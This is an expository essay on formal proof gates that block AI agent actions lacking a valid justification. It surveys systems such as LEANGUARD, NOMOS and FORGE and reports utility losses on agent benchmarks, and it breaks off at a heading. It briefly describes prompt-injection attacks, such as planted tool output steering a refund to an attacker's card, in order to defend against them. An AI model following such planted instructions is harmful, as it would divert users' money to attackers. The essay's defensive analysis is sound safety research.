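# Beneficial AI actions whose justification resists formalization

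## What it takes to prove that an action may be taken

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that takes actions such as sending messages, changing bookings, paying bills and running code. Several proposals for making such agents safe add a *gate*, a program that lets a proposed action run only if it comes with an acceptable justification. In the strictest version, the justification must be a proof written in a fixed formal language and derived from a fixed set of rules. The appeal is that nobody then has to trust the agent or understand how it works inside.

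A gate that requires proof blocks actions that are good for reasons no one has managed to write down as a proof. A nurse who rings a patient because he sounded wrong on the phone has a reason, often a good one, but no proof to submit to the gate. Some of these missing proofs are *closable gaps*, where a workable addition to the language or the rules would supply the proof. Others are *inherent gaps*, where no addition would supply it without assuming the point at issue. Telling the two apart requires a fairly exact understanding of what a gate does.

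### The gate and its parts

The agent proposes an action, such as refunding a certain sum to a certain card, and submits a justification with it. The gate's *verifier* checks whether the justification follows from the *rule base*, the fixed set of axioms, definitions and inference rules that a justification may use. Both the justification and the claim that the action may be taken must be written in the gate's *proof language*, which describes the world through *predicates*, formal terms that are true or false of a thing, such as "named by the user". A proof also needs *premises*, statements it assumes without proving, which usually come from records. The action runs if every step passes, and the gate blocks it if any step fails or lacks evidence.

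Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, describe a working gate of this kind, programmed in Lean, a language that doubles as a proof checker. The agent emits an ordinary tool call, which is a structured request to some outside program such as a shop's order system. The gate intercepts the call, takes a snapshot of the shop's own database and derives from it the facts that the policy needs. Then it applies three kinds of rule. A permit places an action in an authorized class, a requirement adds a condition, and a forbid blocks the action outright:

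allow ⇔ (at least one permit holds) ∧ (every applicable requirement holds) ∧ (no forbid applies) ∧ (no evaluation error)

An action that no permit covers therefore fails by default. The last condition covers missing or malformed data. Without it, a rule that excludes only cancelled orders might allow an order with no recorded status. In one retail exchange, an attacker planted text in a tool's output instructing the agent to charge a price difference to the attacker's gift card. The gate blocked the call because the customer had not confirmed the exchange and the card was not on the account. The agent then asked the customer, and the gate allowed the reissued call. Sankar and colleagues prove that every call the gate allows satisfies the formal policy, provided that the gate's observations match the database and every consequential call passes through the gate.

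Such a scheme does not accept the agent's own claims as evidence. In *NOMOS* (2026), a similar gate, they never enter the store of facts, so a model that has accepted a false "the user has approved this transfer" cannot use it as a premise. Each rule blocks a call either while a predicate holds or until it holds. Every predicate must come from a fixed vocabulary of 34, spread over three customer-service domains, so rules cannot cover anything those predicates cannot describe. Both gates compute the verdict themselves, while in other designs, such as *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026), a certificate accompanies every tool call.

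### A rule base for paying bills

Take an invented agent that pays a household's bills. Its rule base has four rules:

- R1. If the user has named a payee, the payee is approved.
- R2. If an approved payee has sent an invoice, and the amount matches a job the user ordered from that payee, the invoice is due.
- R3. If an invoice is due and the amount is £500 or less, the agent may pay it.
- R4. If an invoice is due and the user has confirmed that exact payment, the agent may pay it.

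The agent proposes to pay invoice 88, from Harlow Plumbing, and supplies this derivation:

1. The user has named Harlow Plumbing. (premise, from the user's instructions)
2. Harlow Plumbing is approved. (from 1 by R1)
3. Harlow Plumbing has sent invoice 88, for £240. (premise, from the invoice file)
4. The user ordered a £240 job from Harlow Plumbing. (premise, from the order file)
5. Invoice 88 is due. (from 2, 3 and 4 by R2)
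6. £240 is no more than £500. (arithmetic)
7. The agent may pay invoice 88. (from 5 and 6 by R3)

Each line of the proof is a premise, a sum, or the result of applying a named rule to earlier lines, so checking the proof requires no knowledge of plumbing.

Now a pipe bursts while the user is on a long flight. Harlow is closed, and its recorded message recommends a firm called Dunmore, which can come within the hour once it receives a £120 call-out fee. Paying is clearly sensible. But any proof that the agent may pay has to end with R3 or R4, since no other rule has that conclusion. Both require an invoice that is due. Only R2 makes an invoice due, and it requires an order from the user, which is missing, and an approved payee. Only R1 approves a payee, and it requires the user to have named that payee. The user's instructions don't name Dunmore, so no proof exists. The same requirement would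 prevent the agent from paying a fake £120 invoice from a swindler.

### Deciding a claim and checking a proof

When rules have this shape, the search always ends. They are close to Datalog, a language of if-then rules over a finite set of names, which *Code-Carrying Authorization* lists among the logics suitable for authorization policies. Datalog rules never create new objects, so a finite set of records yields only finitely many conclusions, and a program can list them all and look for the one in question. A language is *decidable* when a program can always determine, in finite time, whether a claim follows from the rules. Whole-number arithmetic with only addition is also decidable, but it becomes undecidable once the language can also multiply one variable by another.

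Some designers want to express more than a decidable language allows. Appel and Felten (1999), in *Proof-Carrying Authentication*, wanted a server to accept many different access-control schemes, including ones new to it. This required a logic whose formulas can quantify over predicates, and no general procedure can decide every claim in theirs. They therefore had whoever makes a request supply the proof that it is allowed. *Proof checking*, the testing of a supplied proof, stays simple even where deciding is impossible, because the verifier only has to check each line against the rule cited for it.

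In one example, Alice wants to read a file on Bob's server. Bob publishes three assumptions, which are that Charlie is trusted to certify keys, that a certain key is Charlie's, and that a request from Alice is enough to permit reading this file. Alice adds two digitally signed statements, one in which Charlie says that her key is hers and one in which she requests the file. The proof combines these five premises. Charlie's signature shows that Charlie vouches for Alice's key, and because Bob trusts Charlie, it follows that the key is hers. Her signature then shows that the request is hers, and by Bob's third assumption she may read the file. Bob's server only has to check this proof, without searching for one itself.

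If the gate runs a complete decision procedure to the end, a refusal establishes that the rules yield no proof, but if it only checks the proofs it receives, a refusal establishes only that nobody has supplied a valid one yet. A partial search that finds nothing is also inconclusive. Sankar and colleagues took 252 calls that their gate had blocked because of a wrong value in the request, and had a program search a finite list of nearby calls for one that the policy provably admits. For example, an agent that has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and asks for 70 more might get a proved alternative of 40. The search succeeded for 88 of the 252 calls. The other 164 may still have an acceptable edit outside the list.

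### Permitted, harmless, beneficial

Proposals for such gates differ in which claim must be proved. The claim that an action is *permitted* is about the rules. The claim that it is *harmless* is about what it will do in the world. The claim that it is *beneficial* compares what happens if the agent acts with what happens if it does not. Paying Harlow's invoice is provably permitted, but the seven lines contain nothing about whether the payment will empty an account needed for rent the next morning, or whether the boiler was worth repairing.

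*Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposes that robots should "only perform actions that can be proved ethically permissible", and that humans should have access to such a proof for every meaningful action a robot takes. Human overseers choose an ethical code, and engineers translate it into a deontic logic, a logic with operators for what ought to be done. Further axioms state general truths about time and action, and local facts such as a hospital's floor plan.

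In the worked example, two robots are in an intensive care unit. One could switch off a patient's life support to obtain organs for five other people, and the other could delay an expensive painkiller to save money. A theorem prover checks whether each of four candidate ethical codes implies the best outcome, in which neither robot commits its misdeed. Only one does, so that is the code to install. If the automated methods fail to reach a verdict, the robot suspends its behaviour while human overseers resolve the question.

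Bringsjord and colleagues reject testing as a way to establish trust because they consider inductive reasoning unreliable. They are right that a robot can pass every trial and still misbehave later, but their own method also relies on induction. A proof about a patient starts from premises about which drug she is on and which machine she depends on, and people trust the instruments and records behind those premises largely because they have been right before.

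Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge other difficulties. They call their approach "impotent" where humans cannot formulate an ethical code for the robots. Standard deontic logic also breaks down over ordinary misconduct. Suppose that Jones ought to perform a life-saving operation; that it ought to be that, if he operates, he tells the patient he is going to; that if he does not operate, he ought not to tell her so; and that he does not operate. These four statements together imply both that Jones ought to tell the patient and that he ought not to. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a gate with these statements in its rule base could find a proof for any action. Other deontic logics can handle such cases, and Bringsjord and colleagues were working on mechanizing them.

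Showing that an action is harmless requires knowing what it will cause, which an ethical code does not settle. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, imagine DNA synthesizers that will not run and drones that cannot take off without a proof of safety. They assume that the AI systems requesting these actions may be inscrutable or even hostile. Proofs are hard to find but easy to check, so an AI can be allowed to write both the program and the proof, as long as it does not write the proof checker. As an example of a short checker, they cite a 300-line Python verifier for Metamath, a large library of formal mathematics.

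*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines the wider family of such proposals by three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* provides an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In the paper's example of a gate on DNA synthesis, the specification rules out sequences that could help to make a pathogen, and the world model must relate molecular structure to disease. The certificate can give a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation instead of establishing certainty. Either way, it is only as reliable as the world model, and the paper discusses the objection that the world may be too complex for anyone to build a good enough one.

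ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, set out to build a "gatekeeper" along these lines, an AI that would understand the real-world consequences of another agent's actions and keep that agent within agreed specifications. In May 2026 Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, wrote that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely. The programme now puts its money and effort into tools for mathematical modelling and verification instead, with cybersecurity as the first application.

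Benefit is the most demanding of the targets. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that making the change now has higher utility than leaving the code as it is. A typical utility is the expected sum of rewards *r* from the present moment *t* to the end of the machine's life *T*:

u = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) ]

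The axioms have to cover everything the proof needs, including the hardware, the rewards, the time and computation the proof search uses, and whatever the designers know about the environment. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove useful. He is not much troubled by this, because if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, "then humans cannot do much either".

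Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) write in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that proving a change to an agent beneficial is, in most cases, "impossible in practice". For instance, an extra tool may confuse a coding agent whose model was not trained for it, even though adding the tool looks like an obvious gain. So they dropped the proof requirement and tested each rewritten version of their agent on programming benchmarks. On SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks in code repositories, the agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. A benchmark score measures much less than an agent's utility over its lifetime, but these changes were useful, and a machine that required proof would have made few of them.

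### What a refusal shows

A system that allows only actions proven safe will block harmful actions and many harmless ones, and an outside observer can't tell the two kinds of refusal apart. Sometimes the designers intend to block some harmless actions. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss "conservative" specifications, which are sufficient but not necessary for safety, so some safe actions will fail to meet them.

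A missing proof is therefore not, by itself, evidence of harm. Its weight as evidence depends on how many harmless actions have proofs. If the gate is sound, no harmful action has a proof of harmlessness. If a share *p* of harmless actions has one, learning that an action lacks a proof multiplies the odds that it is harmful by 1/(1 − *p*). The odds rise by about one per cent if one harmless action in a hundred has a proof, and a hundredfold if ninety-nine in a hundred do.

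Tegmark and Omohundro seem to have the second sort of domain in mind. Their argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees a proof for any statement that is true in every model of the axioms, meaning every situation the axioms allow. Since computers have only finitely many states, they conclude that if a safety property of such a system has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may well find it. This argument is strong for a chip or a program whose every state the axioms describe.

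It has far less force for Dunmore and the burst pipe. The household's records are consistent with Dunmore being an honest plumber, but also with the firm being a front for thieves. Because the axioms don't rule out either possibility, there is no proof of harmlessness. The lack of a proof doesn't settle which possibility is true, and an ordinary person would have formed a reasonable view about that from the recommendation alone.

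### Four ways to lack a proof

A claim can be true and have no proof because the proof language cannot express it. *Lean4Agent* (2026), a system for verifying the workflows that agents follow, gives an idea of how often this happens. In the evaluated workflows, formal or executable checks could handle 1,302 of the 1,460 predicate annotations. A typical one is whether the agent wrote the specified content to the specified file. The other 158, about 11%, needed a language model's judgement, for example on whether there is enough evidence that a program fix is comprehensive. These workflows had already been chosen for formal treatment, so the share needing judgement may well be higher elsewhere.

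In other cases the language is adequate but a premise is missing. Suppose the user did name Dunmore, aloud, to a neighbour on the way to the airport. "The user has named Dunmore" is then true, and R1 applies to it, but the proof cannot start because no record contains it.

A proof can also fail when all the premises are present but the rules do not yield the conclusion. Suppose the files contain a standing instruction from the user to call whomever Harlow recommends, along with Harlow's recommendation of Dunmore. No rule leads from a recommendation to an approved payee, so the derivation stops. A fifth rule would fix this case, but adding rules could not fix every case, even in principle, because any consistent formal system with a checkable list of axioms and enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. This is Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which Schmidhuber names as the fundamental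 limit on his machine. For a gate on payments or bookings, the more likely problem is that nobody thought of the rule.

Finally, a proof may exist but be too long to find or check, even in a decidable theory. Fischer and Rabin (1974), in *Super-Exponential Complexity of Presburger Arithmetic*, showed that in arithmetic with addition only, the work needed to decide a claim of length *n* grows, in the worst case, at least as fast as 2^(2^(cn)) for some constant *c* greater than zero. The same bound applies to the length of the shortest proofs. If *c* were one tenth, some claims of 60 symbols would need proofs of about 18 billion billion symbols, and ten more symbols in the claim would square that figure.

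A related theorem of theirs concerns the real numbers, and *proving that proving is hard* (2010) uses it to separate proofs that are hard to find from proofs that are too big to write down. A requester with more time or a better search can still bring a gate the first kind, which is the situation Appel and Felten designed for, but no requester can bring it the second. Claims that need such big proofs contain deeply nested uses of "for every" and "there is", which a rule about invoices rarely has, so in practice a gate is more likely to run out of time on a proof of ordinary size.

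### A clinic's scheduling assistant

Such gaps can occur together in a single decision, as an invented case shows. A clinic runs a scheduling assistant behind a gate. The rule base lets the assistant move an appointment if the new slot is free and either the patient has asked for the change or a clinician has ordered it. One patient has a follow-up in six weeks, and the assistant proposes moving it to a free slot tomorrow.

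The assistant has four grounds for this. A risk estimate based on the clinic's past records puts her chance of complications in the coming weeks well above the usual level. She has also sent a message that appears to be a thank-you with a question about her tablets. The assistant reads it as a sign that something is wrong, though it cannot explain what in the wording led it to think so. In a voicemail, she mentions that the friend who drives her will be away in the week of the original appointment. Finally, the assistant expects an early visit to benefit both her and other patients over time, because other patients lose their slots whenever someone comes in as an emergency.

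An experienced receptionist with the same information would probably ring her and offer the slot. The gate can confirm that the slot is free, but it has no request from the patient to move the appointment and no order from a clinician, so the follow-up stays where it was. The clinic's handbook for human staff lets them bring a patient in early "where her condition warrants it". The rule base omits that clause because nobody knew how to write it as a formula.

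## Which useful actions existing rule-based gates refuse

The clinic is invented, but several research groups have put working agents behind gates and counted the legitimate tasks that went undone. Their usual measure is *benign utility*, the share of legitimate tasks an agent completes when nobody is attacking it. Most of the counts come from two public benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ²-bench. AgentDojo gives an agent 97 short tasks in four simulated settings (banking, travel booking, Slack messaging, and an office workspace with email, calendar and files). It mainly tests attacks that plant instructions in text the agent reads, but the tasks can also be run without an attack. τ²-bench simulates customer service, for instance at an airline or a shop. The agent has to follow a written company policy, and a second model plays the customer.

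### From a written policy to rules

*NOMOS* gives the fullest account of lost work, and describes a compiler as well as a gate. The compiler splits a policy written in ordinary prose into clauses. A language model then turns each clause into a candidate rule of the form "block when such-and-such holds", choosing the condition from the fixed vocabulary. It does this five times because its answers vary. A third stage, which uses no language model, repairs or rejects candidate rules that could not work and keeps those on which most of the five attempts agree. The last stage writes out the surviving rules, each with the policy sentence it came from.

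Structural defects appeared in 29 of the 79 machine-written candidate rules for the airline (36.7%) and 7 of the 53 for the shop (13.2%). The shop's policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer first. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform it, so the agent could never have used any tool. An airline rule about asking for confirmation also covered eight tools that only look up information or calculate, so a customer would have had to approve a check on a flight's status. In a separate trial, the designers switched off all the checks in the third stage, and 8 of the 14 resulting rules for the airline and 3 of the 5 for the shop could not function.

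A rule can pass all these checks and still misstate the policy. A telephone company's policy said to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". The compiler produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time anyone should send one. The designers caught the error by replaying the rule against recorded conversations of an agent that had no gate. In that agent's successful runs, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition refused none of 44 calls to the tool that resumes a customer's line, so the remedy was to remove it only from the payment-request tool.

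### Targets the user never named

AgentDojo has no written policy, so the designers wrote a one-page policy for each setting, and the compiler turned each page into three or four rules. The table gives benign utility with and without the gate for an agent built on gemma-4-26B, a small open model.

| Setting | Without gate | With gate | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 75.0% | 70.0% | −5.0 (−20.0 to +10.0) |
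| Banking | 79.2% | 70.8% | −8.3 (−20.8 to +2.1) |
| Workspace | 87.5% | 65.0% | −22.5 (−37.5 to −7.5) |
| Slack | 90.5% | 14.3% | −76.2 (−90.5 to −57.1) |

Chance could explain the losses in travel and banking, since both intervals include zero and there were only 20 travel tasks and 16 banking tasks. Chance is unlikely to explain the other two losses. On Slack, the agent completed 19 of 21 tasks without the gate and 3 with it, and it completed 3 again in a second run with the gate.

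Most of the damage comes from *provenance rules*, which permit an action only if its target came from an approved source. The target may be a recipient, a channel, a web address, a file or a hotel. Here the approved source is the user's own words, though the banking rule also accepts anyone in the account's transaction history. A request such as "summarise the article Bob posted and send it to the team" requires the agent to open a link that the user never typed, and so does an attack that plants a link in a message. The rule checks only whether the user named the target, so it blocks both.

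The gate refused only one legitimate travel task. This low count is partly accidental, because the gate's rule for calendar entries checks only whether the user asked for some change. The rule lets through legitimate entries whose titles the user never dictated, but it also let through one entry that an attacker had ordered. The one refusal was a mistake. The user had asked the agent to "add an event", and the gate's list of verbs that count as asking for a change did not include "add".

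Something similar happened on a larger scale with the Slack rules. When they were compiled without one of the checks, the agent completed 57.1% of its tasks, because one rule tested a recipient field that most Slack tools lack and so never fired on them. Adding the check repaired that rule, and benign utility fell to 14.3%. A gate with broken rules can therefore appear to block fewer useful actions than it would if those rules worked.

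### A bill the agent may not pay

*NOMOS* describes a banking task in which the user asks the agent to pay a December bill and names the file it is in. The agent reads the file, finds an account number, and proposes the payment. The policy allows payments only to recipients whom the account holder has identified in the conversation or who already appear in the transaction history. The account number isn't in the user's messages or the history, so the gate refuses the payment.

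Most people would say that the user had authorized this payment. The user identified the bill and the bill identifies the payee, but no rule extends the approval from one to the other, much as no rule connected Harlow's recommendation to Dunmore. A rule that approved any account number in a document the user names would allow the payment, but it would also approve the attacker's account number, which the bill file contains in the attacked version of this task. The payment is right if the number belongs to the company that is owed the money, and the file cannot establish that.

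A careful human assistant would show the user the number and ask. The banking policy also requires the agent to show it, and a reply containing the number would satisfy the rule. But an AgentDojo task consists of a single instruction, and no user is there to answer. The designers had already dropped a separate confirmation step from the policy for this reason, after seeing how it hurt legitimate runs, so the banking figure is not an independent test. If a user were available, the refusal might require one extra message.

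The bill also explains only part of the banking loss. Over three rounds of the 16 tasks, the agent succeeded in 38 of 48 runs without the gate and in 34 with it. The gate refused payments in three runs. Two refusals concerned this bill, and in the third case the agent had entered the user's own account by mistake as the destination for a refund. The gate did not block any action in the other runs that contributed to the gap.

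### Other gates on the same tasks

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) compares two policies enforced by the same gate, FORGE, which records what earlier text could have influenced each action. The stricter policy forbids consequential actions once the agent has untrusted text in its context. Under that policy, the benign utility of a GPT-4o agent fell from 79.0% to 32.2%. Under a provenance policy, which examines the target of each action separately, it fell to 57.3%. The four NOMOS results, weighted by number of tasks, average a similar fall, from 84% to 56%.

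FORGE's provenance policy accepts some targets that the user never named. If the user asks the agent to delete the largest file, the gate identifies that file from the directory listing and checks that the agent chose it. Although the agent found the target by reading, a proof is available because the user's description matches exactly one file and a program can apply it.

Other designs derive permission from each request instead of a standing policy. In *Progent* (2025), a language model writes a policy for each task and updates it as the work goes on. *NOMOS* reports that Progent's own evaluation on AgentDojo found benign utility of 76.3% with Progent and 79.4% without it. When *NOMOS* tested Progent on the banking tasks with a small open model, utility fell from 79.2% to 62.5%. *NOMOS* found that a policy written for one request is sometimes too narrow even for that request.

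CaMeL, another defence, has a model write a program for the task before it sees any tool's output, so that nothing the agent reads can redirect the plan. *NOMOS* reports a loss of 3 to 32 points, depending on the model. The program has to parse outputs that the model has not yet seen, and AgentDojo's tool descriptions do not give their format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that someone therefore has to add the formats, though only once for each set of tools, and that the original tests already included this repair.

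*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the smallest losses. Across four models, agents completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks with the gate than without it. On Toolathlon, a harder benchmark whose tasks run to dozens of steps, agents succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with the gate and 45 without it. Sapien also has a language model write a policy for each request, but its rules can refer to what the agent has already done and read. For "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy requires the agent to read the invoices first, pay only Acme, and pay only an amount supported by an invoice it has read. The agent may use a value it finds by reading if the value comes from the source the request points to.

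Many of Sapien's harmful refusals happened because the policy-writing model guessed wrongly about data it had not seen. One policy required "London Luxury Hotel" where the database had "London Luxury". One check refused a change to the user's rent "standing order" because the bank had stored it as a one-time payment. Sapien's results are hard to compare with the others because its agents ran on far stronger models, including Claude Opus 5. Sapien also extends permission further than the other systems do. If the user tells the agent to carry out the tasks on a web page, Sapien writes new rules from that page, so whoever can edit the page decides what the agent may do.

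### Bad rules and missing facts

Some of these refusals come from a badly written rule, and others from something the rules cannot express. To tell which, one can compare the facts the gate has about the refused action with those it has about a harmful action it must refuse. If the facts differ, someone can write a rule that uses the difference, but if they are the same, every rule based on those facts will treat the two actions alike.

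By this test the telephone company's rule was simply bad, because the gate had data on whether a bill was overdue. So was an airline rule in *NOMOS*. Under the airline's policy, "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", but those passengers can change cabin. One tool handles both flight and cabin changes, and the compiled rule blocked it altogether, refusing at least four legitimate upgrades in a sample of the designers' recordings. The designers' hand-written reference rules contained the same error, so all 228 of the gate's refusals on the airline recordings appeared correct when checked against them. The hand-written policy of Palumbo and colleagues blocks such a call only if the flights themselves are changing, so it allows cabin changes.

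Bad rules can also pass testing. Palumbo and colleagues had a language model translate the airline policy into rules five times, and revised each version until it agreed on every recorded decision with the same model used separately as a judge. On three new tasks, 8 of 75 trials failed, and 7 of those failures were blocked cancellations. The main fault was that the rules required an approved reason for every cancellation, whereas the policy requires one only when the customer relies on travel insurance. Only three of the recorded decisions concerned cancellations, and the judge had labelled all three as violations, so a rule that refused every cancellation would have passed the test.

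The Slack links are harder to handle. If the gate's only input is whether the user typed the address, no rule can distinguish Bob's article from a planted link. A richer vocabulary might help. For instance, a predicate for "posted by the person the user mentioned" would let through the article and keep out links from strangers, but it would also let through a malicious link posted from Bob's account.

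### Where a refusal helps the agent finish

Gates have often raised the success rate on customer-service tasks. With the *NOMOS* gate, the agent's success rate on a single attempt at an airline task rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, which could be chance. Its estimated rate of succeeding in all three of three attempts rose from 23.0% to 37.0%, which is statistically significant. The single-attempt rate of an agent built on a different model, Llama-3.3-70B, rose from 22.8% to 46.8%. Palumbo and colleagues, using three stronger models, measured a rise from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the shop tasks.

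The gain arises because an agent that breaks the airline's policy usually fails the task. If it cancels a booking the policy protects, for example, it has changed the database and fails whatever it does next. A gate blocks the cancellation and returns an error that names the rule, so the agent can try something else. At the shop, where violations often didn't change the scored result, the NOMOS gate made no significant difference to success.

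Whether an agent can recover from a refusal depends a good deal on what the gate requires. An agent that forgot to ask for confirmation can still ask, but an agent working alone cannot satisfy a rule that the user must have named a link. FORGE refused at least one action in 68 airline trials, and 52 of those trials still succeeded. On AgentDojo's legitimate tasks, FORGE's provenance policy refused at least one action in 151 runs, and only 36 of them succeeded, even though the system repeated the user's request after each batch of tool outputs. The airline agents ran on newer models, which may account for part of the difference.

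Weak models recover poorly from refusals, even in customer-service work. In *The Verifier Tax* (2026), two small models working on airline and shop tasks recovered after at most about a fifth of refusals, and after almost none in complicated shop tasks. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) caution in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, that this result comes from a single study and needs independent replication.

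Replaying rules against old recordings can't show whether an agent would have recovered after being blocked. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) generated rules from an 88-rule policy for medical records and replayed them on recordings of ordinary tasks. The rules blocked between 94% and 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to write to a record, depending on the set-up. The two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to obtain confirmation, and a live agent could have gone back and done both. Mondl and colleagues measured how much of the policy their rules covered, not how much work the agent completed. They warn that developers switch the protection off when rules are too narrow.

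### Tasks with an answer key

The most favourable general evidence for gates comes from Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. They examined three benchmarks for specialized agents, covering customer service, cars and medical records, and judged that formal checks could enforce 74% of the safety and security requirements. Nearly all of those needed only simple checks, such as validating the details of a tool call, and adding the checks maintained or improved task success. This is encouraging for businesses whose rules resemble an airline's, but it leaves about a quarter of the requirements that such checks could not enforce.

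Hong and colleagues also reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security. Of these, 61% state no requirements and rely on common sense, and another 24% give only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. The few benchmarks with checkable rules all concern agents with a narrow job and a short list of tools, for which someone has been able to write rules.

AgentDojo and τ²-bench score success mainly by comparing the final state of a simulated account, inbox or database with the state the task's author specified, so the author must know the right outcome in advance and be able to describe it to a program. The clinic's early appointment would make a poor task of this kind, because its author would have to decide whether moving the patient was right on the basis of a risk estimate, something odd in a thank-you message and a hope of fewer emergencies later.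 Few tasks in these benchmarks depend on such reasons, so the measured losses, from 5 points on travel to 76 on Slack, come almost entirely from actions whose correctness somebody could look up.

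## Actions justified by statistics and track records

The US National Hurricane Center, which has to forecast where a hurricane will be in three days' time, began using AI models in its operational work in June 2025, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Traditional models start from the current state of the atmosphere and solve the equations that govern it. AI models start from the same state but use relationships learned from past weather to predict what comes next, according to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*.

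Google DeepMind's model has been the most successful of these. It learned from global weather data and the records of nearly 5,000 storms. According to DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), its three-day forecasts are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. It uses a grid with points 28 kilometres apart, far coarser than specialists thought necessary for predicting a storm's strength. DeepMind says it is still an open question why the model does so well.

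When Hurricane Isaias formed in October 2026, conventional models first pointed towards south-eastern Louisiana, but DeepMind's model pointed from the start to the western Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) quotes the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry on such models: "We don't know why they might get a forecast right."

In place of an explanation, the center has scores. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, measure how far each forecast position lay from the storm's actual position. They then compare that error, *e_f*, with the error *e_b* of a simple baseline, which uses the habits of past storms and the current storm's motion but no information about the surrounding atmosphere:

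skill = 100 × (e_b − e_f) / e_b

A forecast that is off by 50 nautical miles when the baseline is off by 200 has a skill of 75%. In 2025, the center's official forecasts of Atlantic storm tracks reached 72% at two days, and DeepMind's were slightly better from 12 to 72 hours ahead. Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that DeepMind's model beat the official track forecasts by as much as 30% at five days in the 2026 season up to 6 September.

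An agent that booked evacuation buses because of such a forecast would have an excellent reason for doing so, but not a proof. A physics-based model would not provide a proof either, because its equations are approximations and its starting measurements are imperfect. Forecasters trust its results largely because earlier ones have scored well.

Medicine has relied on this kind of reason for much longer. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Trials have shown that lithium stabilizes mood, although how it does so is still uncertain. Theories about why a treatment should work have sometimes been worse guides than trials. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies, reasoning that removing more tissue would leave less cancer behind, until trials showed that smaller operations worked as well. Researchers expected high doses of beta-carotene and vitamin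 A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but had to stop a large trial early because the people taking them were getting more cancer and dying more often.

Some writers on medical AI conclude that preferring an explainable system to a more accurate one may be a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretability against this charge. A gate raises the narrower question of whether a good track record can serve as a step in a proof.

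### Why "most" is not a rule of proof

Suppose a designer adds a new rule for the household's bill-paying agent: most firms that an established plumber recommends are honest, Harlow recommended Dunmore, so Dunmore is honest. Both premises can be true and the conclusion false, and this feature of inductive reasoning led Bringsjord and colleagues to distrust it. A designer might tolerate an occasional false conclusion, but the pattern "most A are B, this is an A, so this is a B" has other defects.

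A deductive proof remains valid when premises are added, so the seven lines about Harlow's invoice still prove that the agent may pay, whatever else it learns. But if the agent learns that someone broke into Harlow's phone system last night, the statistical argument's two premises about Dunmore remain true and no longer support its conclusion. A statistical argument is therefore good only if it includes all the relevant evidence, which philosophers call the requirement of total evidence.

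A proof cannot establish that condition, because the condition concerns everything outside the proof. An agent that chose its own premises could mention the recommendation and omit the break-in. A gate that takes its facts directly from a database, like the one Sankar and colleagues built, prevents this selection, but only among facts that the database contains. Hurricane forecasters face the same difficulty. The center's operations chief told AFP, in a report carried by eNCA, that an algorithm can show the probability of a track but does not use live aircraft and satellite data on the storm's current structure, so specialists have to add that evidence.

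The conclusion also depends on the *reference class*, the group of past cases used for comparison with the new one. In 2025 DeepMind's model beat the official track forecasts in the Atlantic from 12 to 72 hours ahead. Cangialosi and colleagues found that in the eastern Pacific it beat them from 48 to 120 hours ahead. A 24-hour forecast for an eastern Pacific storm therefore belongs both to the class of all DeepMind forecasts, which have an outstanding record, and to the smaller class of 24-hour eastern Pacific forecasts, where the model did not have that lead. The European weather centre's AI model did well on tracks in 2025, but its forecasts of storm strength were worse than a simple average of past storms, according to Lowry.

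Sometimes nobody can tell in time which class a case belongs to. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather, an early AI model, predicted typhoon tracks from 2020 to 2024 better than physics-based models overall, but worse for the rare storms that turned suddenly. Forecasters would like to switch models for those storms, but to do so they would need to know that a storm will turn before they have forecast its track.

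A medical test shows how much the choice of class can matter. Reiss (2019), in *What Are the Drivers of Induction?*, takes a test that detects 95% of people with a disease and correctly clears 99% of people without it. If a patient comes from a population in which 15% have the disease, the probability that a positive result is right is

(0.95 × 0.15) / (0.95 × 0.15 + 0.01 × 0.85) ≈ 94.4%

If only 1% of the population has the disease, the same formula gives about 49%. The arithmetic is a proof in both cases, but it assumes that the patient is like someone drawn at random from the population. A patient whose doctor referred him because of symptoms is not like someone picked for routine screening.

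### How small risks add up

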